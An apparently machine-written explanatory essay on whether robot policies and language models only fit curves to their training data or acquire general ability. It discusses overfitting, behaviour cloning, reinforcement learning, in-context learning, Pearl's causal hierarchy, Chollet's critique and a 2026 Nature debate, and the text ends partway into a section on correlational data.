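# Curve fitting or general intelligence: what robots and other learned systems can do beyond their training data, and how much data they need

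## How a robot learns from data, and what curve fitting means

Curve fitting is the adjustment of a mathematical function until its outputs match a set of examples. Scientists have long used it to draw a line through measurements, and the same procedure, on a much larger scale, trains today's language models and many of the robots that fold laundry or clear tables. The phrase is also used as a criticism, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made well known, that a system that only fits curves can do no more than reproduce what its data specify. The opposing view is that a function fitted to enough varied data acquires general ability. Robots are useful for examining this disagreement because their training data often consist of a countable set of recordings, which can be compared with what the robot does.

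### A line through four points

Suppose someone hangs weights from a spring and measures how far it stretches: 2.1 cm under one kilogram, 3.9 under two, 6.2 under three and 7.8 under four. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height at zero. These are its parameters. Fitting the line means choosing them so that the average squared gap between line and measurements is as small as possible, which here gives

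stretch = 1.94 × load + 0.15

At 2.5 kg, a load nobody measured, the line gives 5.0 cm, which is very probably about right for a real spring. This is interpolation, since the load lies between the measured examples. At 40 kg the line gives almost 78 cm, but a spring of this kind would have bent out of shape or snapped by then, which the four measurements don't show. Using the line that far outside the examples is extrapolation.

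The average gap on the four measurements is the training error. The average gap on fresh measurements, which were not used in the fitting, is the test error, and that is the one that matters in use. The training error can be low even when the test error is high. A cubic curve has four parameters and can pass through all four points exactly, so its training error is zero. At 2.5 kg it gives 5.06 cm, hardly different from the line. At 7 kg it gives minus 3.6 cm, which would mean that the weight makes the spring shorter. The cubic fits the errors from the shaky hand and the misread ruler as well as the behaviour of the spring. A textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, defines this as overfitting, a closer fit to the training data than to the underlying distribution. According to course notes from Oregon State University, the training error usually keeps falling as training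 continues or models grow, while the test error falls at first and then starts to rise.

A low test error reliably predicts how well a robot will perform in use only if the situations it meets there come from the same distribution as its training and test data. A difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift. A robot that trained in one kitchen and works in another faces this shift, so a good score in the first kitchen does not guarantee good performance in the second.

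When a function has one input and two parameters, anyone can see on a graph where the data stop. A robot's controlling function may have billions of parameters and take several camera images as input, so "between the examples" no longer has an obvious meaning. Whether a red mug on a low shelf and a wine glass on a high one are neighbours depends on which features of the images the fitted function uses. Much of the argument about curve fitting depends on which features those are.

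### Turning demonstrations into a policy

A policy is the function that turns what a robot senses, together with any instruction, into its next actions. To demonstrate putting a cup on a shelf, for example, an operator moves the robot's arms by remote control (teleoperation). Many times a second, a computer stores the camera images, the joint sensor readings and the operator's command. Each recording, called a demonstration, is a long list of pairs, each consisting of an observation and an action. Fifty ten-second demonstrations, with data stored fifty times a second, make 25,000 pairs.

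Behaviour cloning fits a policy to those pairs. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, which describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, give the objective in a form that comes down to this:

maximise the average of log π(a | o, c)

Here o stands for the recent observations, c for the instruction and any other context, and a for the actions the operator took next. The expression π(a | o, c) is the probability the policy gave those actions. Taking the logarithm heavily penalizes the policy for giving a recorded action a low probability. The penalty, which is the negative logarithm, is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training takes thousands of gradient steps, each of which shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the average log probability.

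If the policy's distribution is a bell curve of fixed width around one predicted action, maximising log π is the same as minimising the squared gap between the predicted and recorded actions, as in the spring example. But if half the operators carry the cup round the left side of a vase and half round the right, the action with the smallest average squared gap goes straight into the vase. Newer policies therefore use richer distributions. Diffusion and flow-matching policies start from random numbers and gradually refine them into an action, which can go left or right of the vase. They also predict a stretch of motion at a time, called an "action chunk". π0.7 computes 50 steps and carries out 15 or 25 of them before computing a new chunk from new images.

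The objective contains no term for success. A policy scores well by giving high probability to what the operator did, whether or not the cup ended up on the shelf. At run time, small departures from the demonstrations can carry the robot into situations that no operator recorded, where its errors build up. The objective also treats clumsy and graceful demonstrations alike. Ai and colleagues label their recordings for speed, quality (from 1 to 5) and mistakes, and then request quality 5 when the robot is working. In their laundry tests, the policy kept improving as they added labeled recordings of mixed quality, whereas adding them without labels could make it worse.

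### Code, examples and rewards

The oldest way to specify behaviour is to write down the steps, rather than show examples. For the cup, a programmer might tell the robot to find the rim in the image, move the gripper ten centimetres above it, descend, close until the fingers meet resistance, lift, go to the shelf's coordinates and open. *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes such explicit programming as encoding the task logic, control laws and planning models directly. The system only measures and executes, so the programmer has to plan for everything else, including a cup lying on its side, a full shelf and a wet glass that slips.

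An operator who gives demonstrations never states a rule, so the system has to work out which features of the recordings matter. It has to determine, for example, whether the wrist turned because of the handle or out of habit, and whether the cup belongs on that shelf or on any free surface at that height. Huang and colleagues mention a robot that puts an object in the correct place but violates a requirement to grasp it by the handle. Fifty recordings may be consistent with several rules, and fitting produces one of them without anyone having chosen it.

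In reinforcement learning, people specify only the result they want. The robot makes many attempts, often in simulation, a test scores them, and training raises the probability of the actions in the attempts that scored well. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. It then compares attempts within a group by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two attempts in a group of eight succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The system has to find the whole method itself, since a shove that ends with the cup in place gets the same reward as a careful grasp.

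If all eight attempts fail, however, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues found that training failed completely when the starting model never succeeded, and brought negligible gains when the model succeeded less than 5% of the time. So engineers tend to combine the approaches, using demonstrations to train a policy until it sometimes succeeds and then rewards to improve it further. These systems can also still use conventional code, such as the simple controller in π0.7 that converts the model's output into joint motion.

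### One cup, from pretraining to a prompt

For a policy trained from scratch on fifty recordings, "shelf" is only a label that accompanies certain images. A vision-language-action model instead starts as a vision-language model, which has already learned from web data to describe images and answer questions about them. Engineers then train it further to output robot actions. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes one such model, whose training data included captions and questions about web images, demonstrations from several kinds of robot, and sessions in which a person talked a robot through a chore step by step. When the model runs, it first writes its next step as text, such as "pick up the cup", then converts that step into one second of joint commands.

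This stage, training on large and varied data before anyone has chosen a particular task, is called pretraining. In the cup task, it helps the robot recognise which object is the cup. Physical Intelligence trained a second version without the web data and had both versions move named objects of unfamiliar kinds into a drawer. The full version succeeded 94% of the time, and the version without web data succeeded 74% of the time. With familiar objects, they performed about equally well, at 83% and 82%.

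*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares three starting points for one model design learning a series of simulated tabletop tasks. The model averaged 66% success when it started from random parameters, 90% when it started from a vision-language model that had never trained on robot data, and 86% when large-scale robot pretraining was added. In this setting, pretraining on images and text raised success substantially, but adding recordings from other robots brought no visible further gain, perhaps because the benchmark supplies its own demonstrations of the motions it tests.

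Now the robot enters a home where cups go on a narrow glass shelf above the sink. One option is fine-tuning, in which an engineer records demonstrations at that shelf and continues training on them, so the parameters change and stay changed.

In-context learning does not change the model's parameters. The demonstration goes into the model's input, next to the live camera images, and influences the next actions as an instruction does. When the demonstration is removed, the robot behaves as before. *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024) introduced an early policy that learns this way, the In-Context Robot Transformer, which took recorded robot motions of a new task as its prompt. According to a review, *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a few videos can also serve as the prompt.

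Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports results for both options in one model. On ten short tasks, including opening jars and working zippers, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average with a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its input, and 83% of the time after ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task, or about fifty demonstrations. Those ten steps changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, and the company suggests that fine-tuning slightly reconfigures knowledge the model already has. That seems plausible, since such a small update could hardly build the skill from nothing. But small changes in parameters can have large effects on output, so the percentage alone is not enough to confirm it.

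Huang and colleagues point out that researchers use "one-shot" both for giving a robot a single demonstration as input and for using that demonstration to update its weights with a gradient step. They also warn that broad pretraining strengthens familiar habits, which may conflict with a new example. A robot whose training data contain many examples of cups being placed on tables might put a cup on the table even when the demonstration shows it going elsewhere. Their test is to change the demonstration, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. An attempt is zero-shot if the robot gets only the sentence "put the cup on the shelf" and has no training data for that task.

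### Four meanings of "it only reproduces its data"

People who say that a learned robot only reproduces its data may mean that it replays its recordings, that it interpolates between them, that it recombines parts of them, or that even its apparently new strategies came from them. Different evidence bears on each of these four claims.

Replay is the crudest. The robot runs a recorded motion again. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place, and then put the cup in between those places. To see what the robot was doing they computed a similarity score,

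S = 1 − d(robot, nearest) / d(nearest, second nearest)

where d is the average distance between two motions, and "nearest" and "second nearest" are the recordings closest to what the robot did. An exact replay scores 1. A motion halfway between the two recordings scores 0.5. The policy stayed close to one of the recorded motions, even when the researchers showed it pictures of a cat and a dog. They then built an actual lookup table, which finds the most similar stored observation and runs the stored actions. On fairly small datasets it matched the diffusion policy in 0.34% of the computing time.

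This policy had overfitted badly by the textbook definition, with a low training error and a high test error, yet such policies work well on real robots. He and colleagues suggest this is because the policy keeps retrieving new chunks as new images arrive. Replaying short pieces can thus handle some variation that no single recording covers. Success with the cup in a new place is therefore poor evidence of interpolation, and testing for it requires comparing the motions themselves. The result also comes from small datasets. In a toy version of the problem, a large network fitted to 20 points on the outline of a star reproduced those 20 points, while the same network fitted to 100,000 points traced the star. In 2025 He and colleagues thought that robot policies might make the same shift with more data, but had not done so yet.

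If the robot interpolated instead, the score would be near 0.5 when the cup was midway between two recorded positions, and the robot's path would shift smoothly as someone moved the cup. Performance should fall as the cup moves outside the region the recordings cover.

A test of recombination, or compositional generalisation, needs data that contain the parts of a task but not the whole. For example, the data might show cups being put on tables and books being put on shelves, but never a cup being put on a shelf. A blend of the two motions would accomplish neither task, so a robot that shelves the cup on request has joined the grasp from one set of recordings to the placement from the other. The test is harder if the data favour the wrong action. Ai and colleagues instructed π0.7 to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when they had recordings of the opposite task and had collected none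 of this one. A policy that only replayed or interpolated its data would take the food to the microwave again. π0.7 could follow the reversed instruction, where earlier models struggled, but it depended on generated pictures of what the scene should look like next. Those pictures came from a separate image model pretrained on web data, so some of the recombining happened in that model and not in the policy.

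It is hardest to show that a robot's strategy appears in none of its training recordings. Li and colleagues report a possible example from a simulated task of moving a can to a pot. In every demonstration the robot grasps the can, moves it and puts it down, but after reinforcement learning the policy pushed the can across the table instead. This rules out replay of the task's demonstrations and interpolation between them. Ruling out recombination would require searching everything the model ever trained on, because its pretraining included other robots' recordings, and a push in any of those could explain the result.

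Generalist AI attempted such a search. It fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of a person sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave the robot a dustpan. The robot scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched 1,891,392 pretraining scenes by language and found nothing that closely resembled what the robot did. That is better evidence than most, but a search by language finds only what the descriptions mention, so it could miss a brief scoop in a scene described as kitchen cleaning.

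Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset is so large that related skills may be in it under another label, and that π0.7 may be "remixing" them. In their view, such remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation anyway. That is a fair reply for someone who just wants a robot that can do household chores. It does less to settle the dispute about curve fitting, because a system that can only recombine skills should fail at a task whose parts are missing from its data, while a system that can find new strategies should sometimes succeed.

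The boundary also depends on how finely one divides up a skill. In the recordings of a shirt-bagging task, operators used one robot arm to hold the bag open and the other to put the shirt in. π0.7, controlling a larger robot with a single arm, picked up the shirt and dropped it in. No recording of that task shows the one-armed method. But picking things up and putting them down are among the most common actions in robot data, so this looks more like recombination than a new strategy.

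One model can also behave differently from task to task. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and between 60% and 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that has no training data for them.

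## The view that learned systems only fit curves

Judea Pearl's objection is about the kinds of question a learned system can answer. The difficult kinds come up in familiar tasks too, so success on new tasks, even at π0.7's rates, would not by itself answer him. Pearl won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2011, largely for his work on Bayesian networks. These let a machine work out, for example, that malaria is the most likely explanation when a patient comes back from Africa with a fever. After that work he turned to cause and effect, and came to think that most of his field had not followed him. In a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was stuck at the level of associations, and that its impressive achievements all "amount to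 just fitting a curve to data".

He said that machine learning did impress him, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. He wanted to know whether a robot scientist could plan an experiment and find something new, and he thought it would need a model of how its environment works. He expected people to program such models at first, and machines to propose and revise their own later.

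### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about the world into three levels. Questions at the lowest level, seeing, have the form P(y | x), the probability of y in cases where x happened. Records are enough to answer them. A shop's records, for example, can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.

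The next kind of question is about doing. It has the form P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone intervenes to set x. An example is how much toothpaste the shop will sell if it doubles the price. The shop can't settle this from old records, even if the price was once that high, because conditions then may have been quite different. For instance, a shortage may have pushed up the price and also made people stock up.

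The top level is imagining, which means working out what would have happened if x had occurred, when in fact something else did. Pearl's example is what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given his current earnings and the fact that he left after two years.

Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and according to Pearl no amount of lower-level data can replace it. A system that takes in only observations is therefore confined to the level of seeing. It can't tell whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise or the other way around, as Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) put it in a newspaper article. Some researchers objected that deep learning differs from textbook curve fitting because it aims to minimise overfitting rather than maximise fit. Pearl replied that the objective makes no difference if the system optimises some property of the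 observed data without reference to the world outside them.

A later chapter, *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021), proves a general result of this kind, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. "Almost always" is meant in the mathematical sense that exceptions exist, but a random choice among the possible causal mechanisms has zero probability of hitting one.

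### A thousand grasps

Suppose a company logs 1,000 grasps by teleoperated robots, half on fragile objects and half on sturdy ones. The operators mostly grip the fragile objects softly and the sturdy ones firmly.

| Objects | Soft grips | Broken | Firm grips | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Sturdy | 100 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| All | 500 | 40 (8%) | 500 | 30 (6%) |

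Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that soft grips are worse. But fragile objects break much less often in a soft grip, and sturdy ones never break at all. Soft grips look bad because operators used them on the objects most likely to break. Seeing and doing give different sums:

P(break | soft) = 0.10 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.08

P(break | do(soft)) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.05

Both lines use the same breakage rates and differ only in the weights given to those rates. Of the objects that operators gripped softly, 80% were fragile, but if the robot gripped everything softly, only 50% would be. For firm grips, the same calculation gives a breakage rate of 6% among the objects that operators gripped firmly and 15% if the robot gripped everything firmly. Gripping everything softly would therefore break 50 objects in 1,000, compared with 150 for gripping everything firmly.

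The log has a row for each kind of object, but the calculation also relied on fragility having influenced the choice of grip, which the log doesn't record. The same numbers could come from a log with rows labelled "slipped" and "held", where the operators chose each grip by tossing a coin. In that case, 80% of objects gripped softly would slip, against 20% of those gripped firmly, the softness would cause the difference, and only objects that slipped would ever break. Correcting for slipping would be a mistake, because slipping is part of how a soft grip breaks objects. Gripping everything softly really would break 8% of objects, and gripping everything firmly would break 6%.

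The two logs contain the same numbers, but the better grip is soft in one case and firm in the other. A system that had only the numbers could not tell the cases apart, however long it trained. Pearl points out that when three variables are connected like this, the data can't test the assumption that determines the answer.

Behaviour cloning avoids the question because it copies the operators' choice of grip whatever the result. If fragile objects look different from sturdy ones, a policy that copied the operators perfectly would break 70 objects in 1,000, as they did. Always gripping softly would break only 50. If the operators instead knew which objects were fragile from a packing list that the cameras never saw, the best-fitting policy would grip a random half of the objects softly and break 100.

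Imagining what would have happened is harder still. Suppose a firm grip has broken a fragile object, and its owner asks whether a soft grip would have saved it. A perfect experiment could show how often each grip breaks fragile objects, say 10% of the time for soft grips and 30% for firm ones. If every object that breaks in a soft grip would also break in a firm one, then a third of the objects broken by firm grips would have broken anyway, and the chance that a soft grip would have saved this one is 67%. If the two grips break entirely different objects, the chance is 100%. No experiment can show which is true, because nobody can go back to before the object broke and grip it softly instead.

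### How text changed Pearl's argument

Pearl's argument assumes that the data are bare observations, but text can also contain causal information. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, his co-author Mackenzie (2023) asked him about ChatGPT, and Pearl said it had made him reconsider his proof. He had overlooked the possibility that a program could cite causal information from its training text without having any of the underlying data. He had tested ChatGPT on a puzzle from their book, in which two riflemen fire on a captain's signal and kill a prisoner, and the question is whether the prisoner would be alive if one of them had not fired. ChatGPT first replied that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the other man's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, and Pearl graded that answer an A+.

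Pearl accepted that his restrictions no longer held for systems trained on text. He still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and he expected that users would have to prompt it again from scratch for a problem with the same structure on another topic, such as inoculations. Experiments on causal learning can test this expectation because it concerns behaviour.

Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A robot that handled the fragile and sturdy objects with grips chosen by coin toss would find breakage rates near 5% and 15% without any theory of fragility. But Pearl said that such a system can infer nothing about an action it has never tried, or about the joint effect of two actions from trying each alone. This seems too strong. A function fitted to trials at several grip forces will give a sensible estimate for a force in between if breakage changes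 smoothly with force, though it would not usefully predict breakage with a suction cup.

Pearl was no more optimistic by January 2026. According to StationLM's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), a machine-made transcript of his conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, he said that more data and computing power cannot overcome certain mathematical limits. In his view, language models summarise world models that people have written down rather than discovering them from data. On medical treatment, for example, they take in the interpretations of doctors who already know how the disease works, not the hospital's raw records.

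In 2018 Pearl held that learned systems could not answer causal questions, but he now holds that they answer with borrowed knowledge. He acknowledged to Mackenzie that people also borrow most of their knowledge, from teachers and books, but added that humans are born with a causal template, which they keep updating. Borrowed knowledge could be very useful to a robot. Web text contains many sentences about eggs and wine glasses, and a model pretrained on it could learn that an object is fragile before anyone picks it up, a fact missing from the grasping log. It is less obvious that this knowledge would affect how hard the gripper closes.

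### A store that interpolates

François Chollet, who created the Keras library for building neural networks, bases his criticism on the description of trained networks in his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*. It describes deep learning models as big curves fitted to large datasets, and each curve as a kind of database. He calls the database interpolative because it also gives outputs that lie between the stored items, and static because the parameters stay fixed after training. In this account, a prompt works as an address. Someone who asks for a pirate-style explanation of how to sort a list retrieves knowledge about sorting and then a program for talking like a pirate. Replacing "pirate" with "buccaneer" leads to a nearby address and a slightly different answer.

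Chollet considers in-context learning a form of retrieval too. He thinks language models collect millions of small text-processing programs during training, and the examples in a prompt only select one. By the same reasoning, a robot that opens a jar after a single demonstration already had a jar-opening program. The lookup table that matched a diffusion policy on small datasets is close to a literal example of the database he describes.

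Much of Chollet's evidence consists of failures on inputs that resemble the training data. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the web is full of the trick question in which the weights are equal. An image classifier whose training photographs included leopards but no sofas labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard. Developers corrected the steel and feathers answer, but Chollet argues that they fix such failures one at a time without fixing the cause.

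Chollet relies most on the example of addition. When a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is trained on hundreds of thousands of sums such as 4357 + 8936, it gets new sums right very often but still makes occasional mistakes. He argues that this happens because a network is a fixed chain of smooth transformations, which suits image recognition but not step-by-step rules such as carrying a one, so the network estimates answers from similar sums. He puts the accuracy of language models that add without running code at about 70%.

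The addition example supports Chollet less than he suggests. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so half a million training sums would cover about 0.6% of them, and a lookup table would fail on nearly all the rest. Averaging the answers to the most similar sums would give a total of about the right size but would usually get the last digits wrong. A network that gets every digit right most of the time has probably learned part of the structure of addition, though its errors show that it hasn't learned all of it. The pirate example also fits poorly with Chollet's view that these models cannot recombine what they know when they are in use, because the training data need not contain any advice about sorting in pirate speech.

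His argument also depends heavily on the database being static, and the strongest systems since late 2024 have not been static. Chollet reports that on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles he designed to be unlike anything in the training data, language models improved only from 0% to about 10% while their scale grew roughly 50,000-fold. Then OpenAI's o3, which works through many reasoning steps before it answers, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computation. Chollet calls this the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model, though an expensive one. He attributes it to the model adapting during the test, by searching through possible solutions or by training further on the puzzle's examples.

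But o3 is also a network with fitted parameters. Unlike earlier models, it could use its intermediate results as input to further steps. So the limits Chollet describes apply mainly to a single pass through a frozen network. They are a stronger objection to a policy that turns images straight into motor commands than to a system that reasons first.

### Two replies in Nature

In 2026 *Nature* published an article by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues arguing that language models already have human-level intelligence. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote one of the replies. A preprint of their argument is titled *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that the article treats high scores on particular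 tasks as if they were intelligence itself.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors base their main argument on a well-known point in psychology, that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors note that this does not show abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the trained setting. They describe a similar gap in a comparison of how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models kept giving confident ratings, even when told in the input that the evidence was uncertain.

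The comparison is good evidence that the models were judging differently, but the researchers found the difference by varying the evidence and observing the models' behaviour. Harder tests would expose a pigeon's limits in the same way. The argument therefore gives more reason to distrust narrow tests than to distrust behavioural evidence in general. If matching outputs don't reveal the process behind them, they also can't show that the process is mere approximation.

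Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount the proofs that language models have found for open problems on the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they attribute these proofs mostly to fast search and the recombination of known techniques, and add that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Their point about recombination would apply even to a proof of a famous problem that many mathematicians had failed to solve, where obscurity could not be the explanation. But mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known techniques, so recombination does little to distinguish language models from them.

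In a one-paragraph reply in *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and his colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare their outputs. He argues that human intelligence is a natural phenomenon and the source of our concept of intelligence. Nobody fully understands the mechanism behind it, and we have no rival to intelligence as an explanation of what people do. Language models, by contrast, are artefacts with a known operating principle, which is statistical optimisation to predict tokens (words or pieces of words). In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without appealing to understanding. He allows that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but argues that establishing it would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

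But "optimisation of token prediction" describes how engineers arrive at the parameters, not what the finished network does with a sentence. David Bau, who studies the internal workings of neural networks at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that training strengthens a network's connections when it gets answers right and weakens them when it gets answers wrong, but that how the network then does its tasks internally is a mystery. Vannacci grants that the complexity makes the steps hard to retrace but treats this as a side issue, even though the dispute is about those steps. Knowing that training favoured correct predictions doesn't tell us whether a model that correctly adds 4357 and 8936 carries the one or guesses from similar sums. These two methods would lead to different errors on new sums.

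His test is also impossible for any machine to pass, because a sufficiently detailed account of a machine's mechanism explains everything it does. The same is presumably true of a brain. A weaker version would be reasonable, in which a system isn't credited with understanding when a simpler explanation predicts its behaviour equally well. But the simpler explanation has to make predictions, such as which tasks the system will fail, before anyone tests the system.

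### From the training method to the ability

Saying that a system "only fits curves" assumes that how it acquired its parameters limits what it can do with them. The usual reply is that a training method does not determine what the resulting function computes. Fitting selects one function from a large family, which may include both a table of remembered sums and the method of carrying that children learn at school. Both would match the training sums perfectly. Similarly, the four spring measurements allowed both a sensible line and a cubic that went badly wrong at 7 kg.

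A network could in principle learn to compute a causal model too, if the causal model can be written as a standard statistical one. A forum post, *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, calls it paradoxical that Pearl insists causal models are fundamentally different from statistics but also shows how to implement one as a standard statistical model.

Pearl comes close to the same principle. *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (Pearl, 2021) responds to a lecturer who held that all knowledge comes from observed data, some of it passed down through culture or genes. Pearl called it a mistake to equate the content of human knowledge with its origin in the senses, but he allowed that the lecturer's picture might be a valid model of evolution. He objected that evolution is too slow to imitate, and that people need knowledge in a form they can inspect and in the language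 of cause and effect. These are reasons not to rely on fitting alone, but they don't show that fitting must fail.

Pearl's part of the critics' answer is the most secure. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which other researchers proved about his three levels, shows a limit on the information in the data, whatever function one fits to them. In the grasping example, a network could well learn a correct causal model for fragile objects, but only by luck, because the data would fit the model for slipping ones equally well. Even if the network can represent both models, choosing between them requires further information from text, the robot's own trials or assumptions that engineers build in.

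Chollet replies that a training method can restrict the outcome without fully determining it. He argues that models take any shortcut that fits their training data, and that for most tasks either no network of reasonable size can do the job or training has no practical way to find one. This is a good reason not to assume that a network has found the general method just because one exists. The diffusion policy that replayed its cup recordings is an example of a network that took a shortcut. But how often this happens has to be measured, and it can change with the amount and variety of the data.

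The evidence so far gives the sceptics limited support. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from July 2026, found little hard evidence that larger models would soon stop improving. It described the view that they would as a hunch, though one shared by leading researchers such as Yann LeCun. Pearl and Chollet offer more developed arguments, but Pearl's requires purely observational data, and Chollet's is strongest against a frozen network that answers in one pass. A policy trained from scratch on fifty demonstrations nearly meets both conditions, but a robot model meets neither if it has learned from web text and its own attempts and works out its next step in words before it moves.

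## The view that fitting enough data produces general ability

People who credit trained systems with general ability usually argue from what the systems do, and treat how engineers trained them as a separate matter. The best-known recent statement of this view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* article that Quattrociocchi, Vannacci and others answered. The four researchers, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models do too.

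### Judging machines as we judge people

We can conclude that a colleague understands a problem without looking inside her head. We talk to her and watch her solve things, and understanding explains what we see better than luck or memorised answers would. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. Chen and his co-authors, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, ask us to judge machines the same way, by accumulating evidence and treating no single test as decisive.

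They begin with a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson's account of the article for their university describes three tiers of evidence. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. (In a March 2025 experiment at the same university, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.) The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. According to the article, frontier models meet the first two tiers, and general intelligence does not require the third, which very few people reach.

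A made-up example shows how such evidence accumulates. Suppose a student who understands algebra passes a new exam 80% of the time, and a student who has only memorised old papers passes 10% of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that a student understands algebra by eight, so three passes on unrelated exams multiply them by 512. If the old papers contained the exam questions, both students will pass, so a pass is not evidence of understanding.

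The rival explanation is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on truly new problems. This prediction is testable, but Chen and colleagues complain that critics keep changing it. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, a page of extracts from February 2026, includes their remark that "hypotheses that retreat before each new success" amount to dogma. They have a point, because a critic who always expects failure just beyond the latest achievement is no longer making a specific prediction.

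The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, accepts that this is an inference to the best explanation but says it has to use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. In his example, shoppers can recognise real fruit at a glance, but would be wise to look more closely if they knew people had spent years making convincing imitations. He adds that a large enough look-up table could store a good reply to every possible input, and nobody would call the table intelligent.

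No such table could exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of twenty words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant. He is right if the question is what "intelligence" means, but size matters when explaining how a real system works. A language model cannot store replies to most of the questions it answers, so it must produce them some other way. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) makes the related point that a language model can diagnose a patient or translate a sentence, while a reference work such as Wikipedia can't. Maudlin also replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

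### What general intelligence does not require

Much of the *Nature* article tries to separate what intelligence needs from what humans happen to have. According to Johnson, it argues that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a brain-like design or better-than-human performance. It also excludes speed, efficiency and profitability, which it says companies have wrongly added to the definition. An earlier Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compares today's models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable beside modern machines but already general-purpose.

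The lack of a body is the objection that matters most for robots. Chen and colleagues answer that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being any less intelligent. They conclude that motor ability is separable from general intelligence. Hawking is an awkward example, because he learned about the world with a working body before he lost the use of it. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, also notes that Chen and colleagues shift their definition. They first measure machines against the cognitive tasks that humans can do, then call it an anthropocentric bias to include tasks that involve movement.

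Critics also point out that language models need large amounts of data, while children learn concepts from a few examples. Supporters reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This is true of chess, but it is less convincing for general ability, which includes learning new games. The slower learner would probably take longer to learn the next game too.

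A better reply is that slow training can produce a system that then learns quickly. The robot model that opened jars after one demonstration in its input had already gone through very long pretraining. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument more broadly. People's ability to combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly was some of the strongest evidence that human minds work with symbols, and the paper argues that neural networks now show similar abilities. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher who commented at Daily Nous, still thinks the gap between a baby's experience and a model's billions of words is too wide for both to be learning in the same way. She may well be right, but a different way of learning could still lead to general ability.

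### Correlations and experiments

The article also claims that all intelligence, in people and machines alike, has to find structure in "correlational data". A post on a statistics blog asks in its title how far this is true. If it is, nobody can dismiss a machine for having learned only correlations, because people would have learned everything from correlations too.

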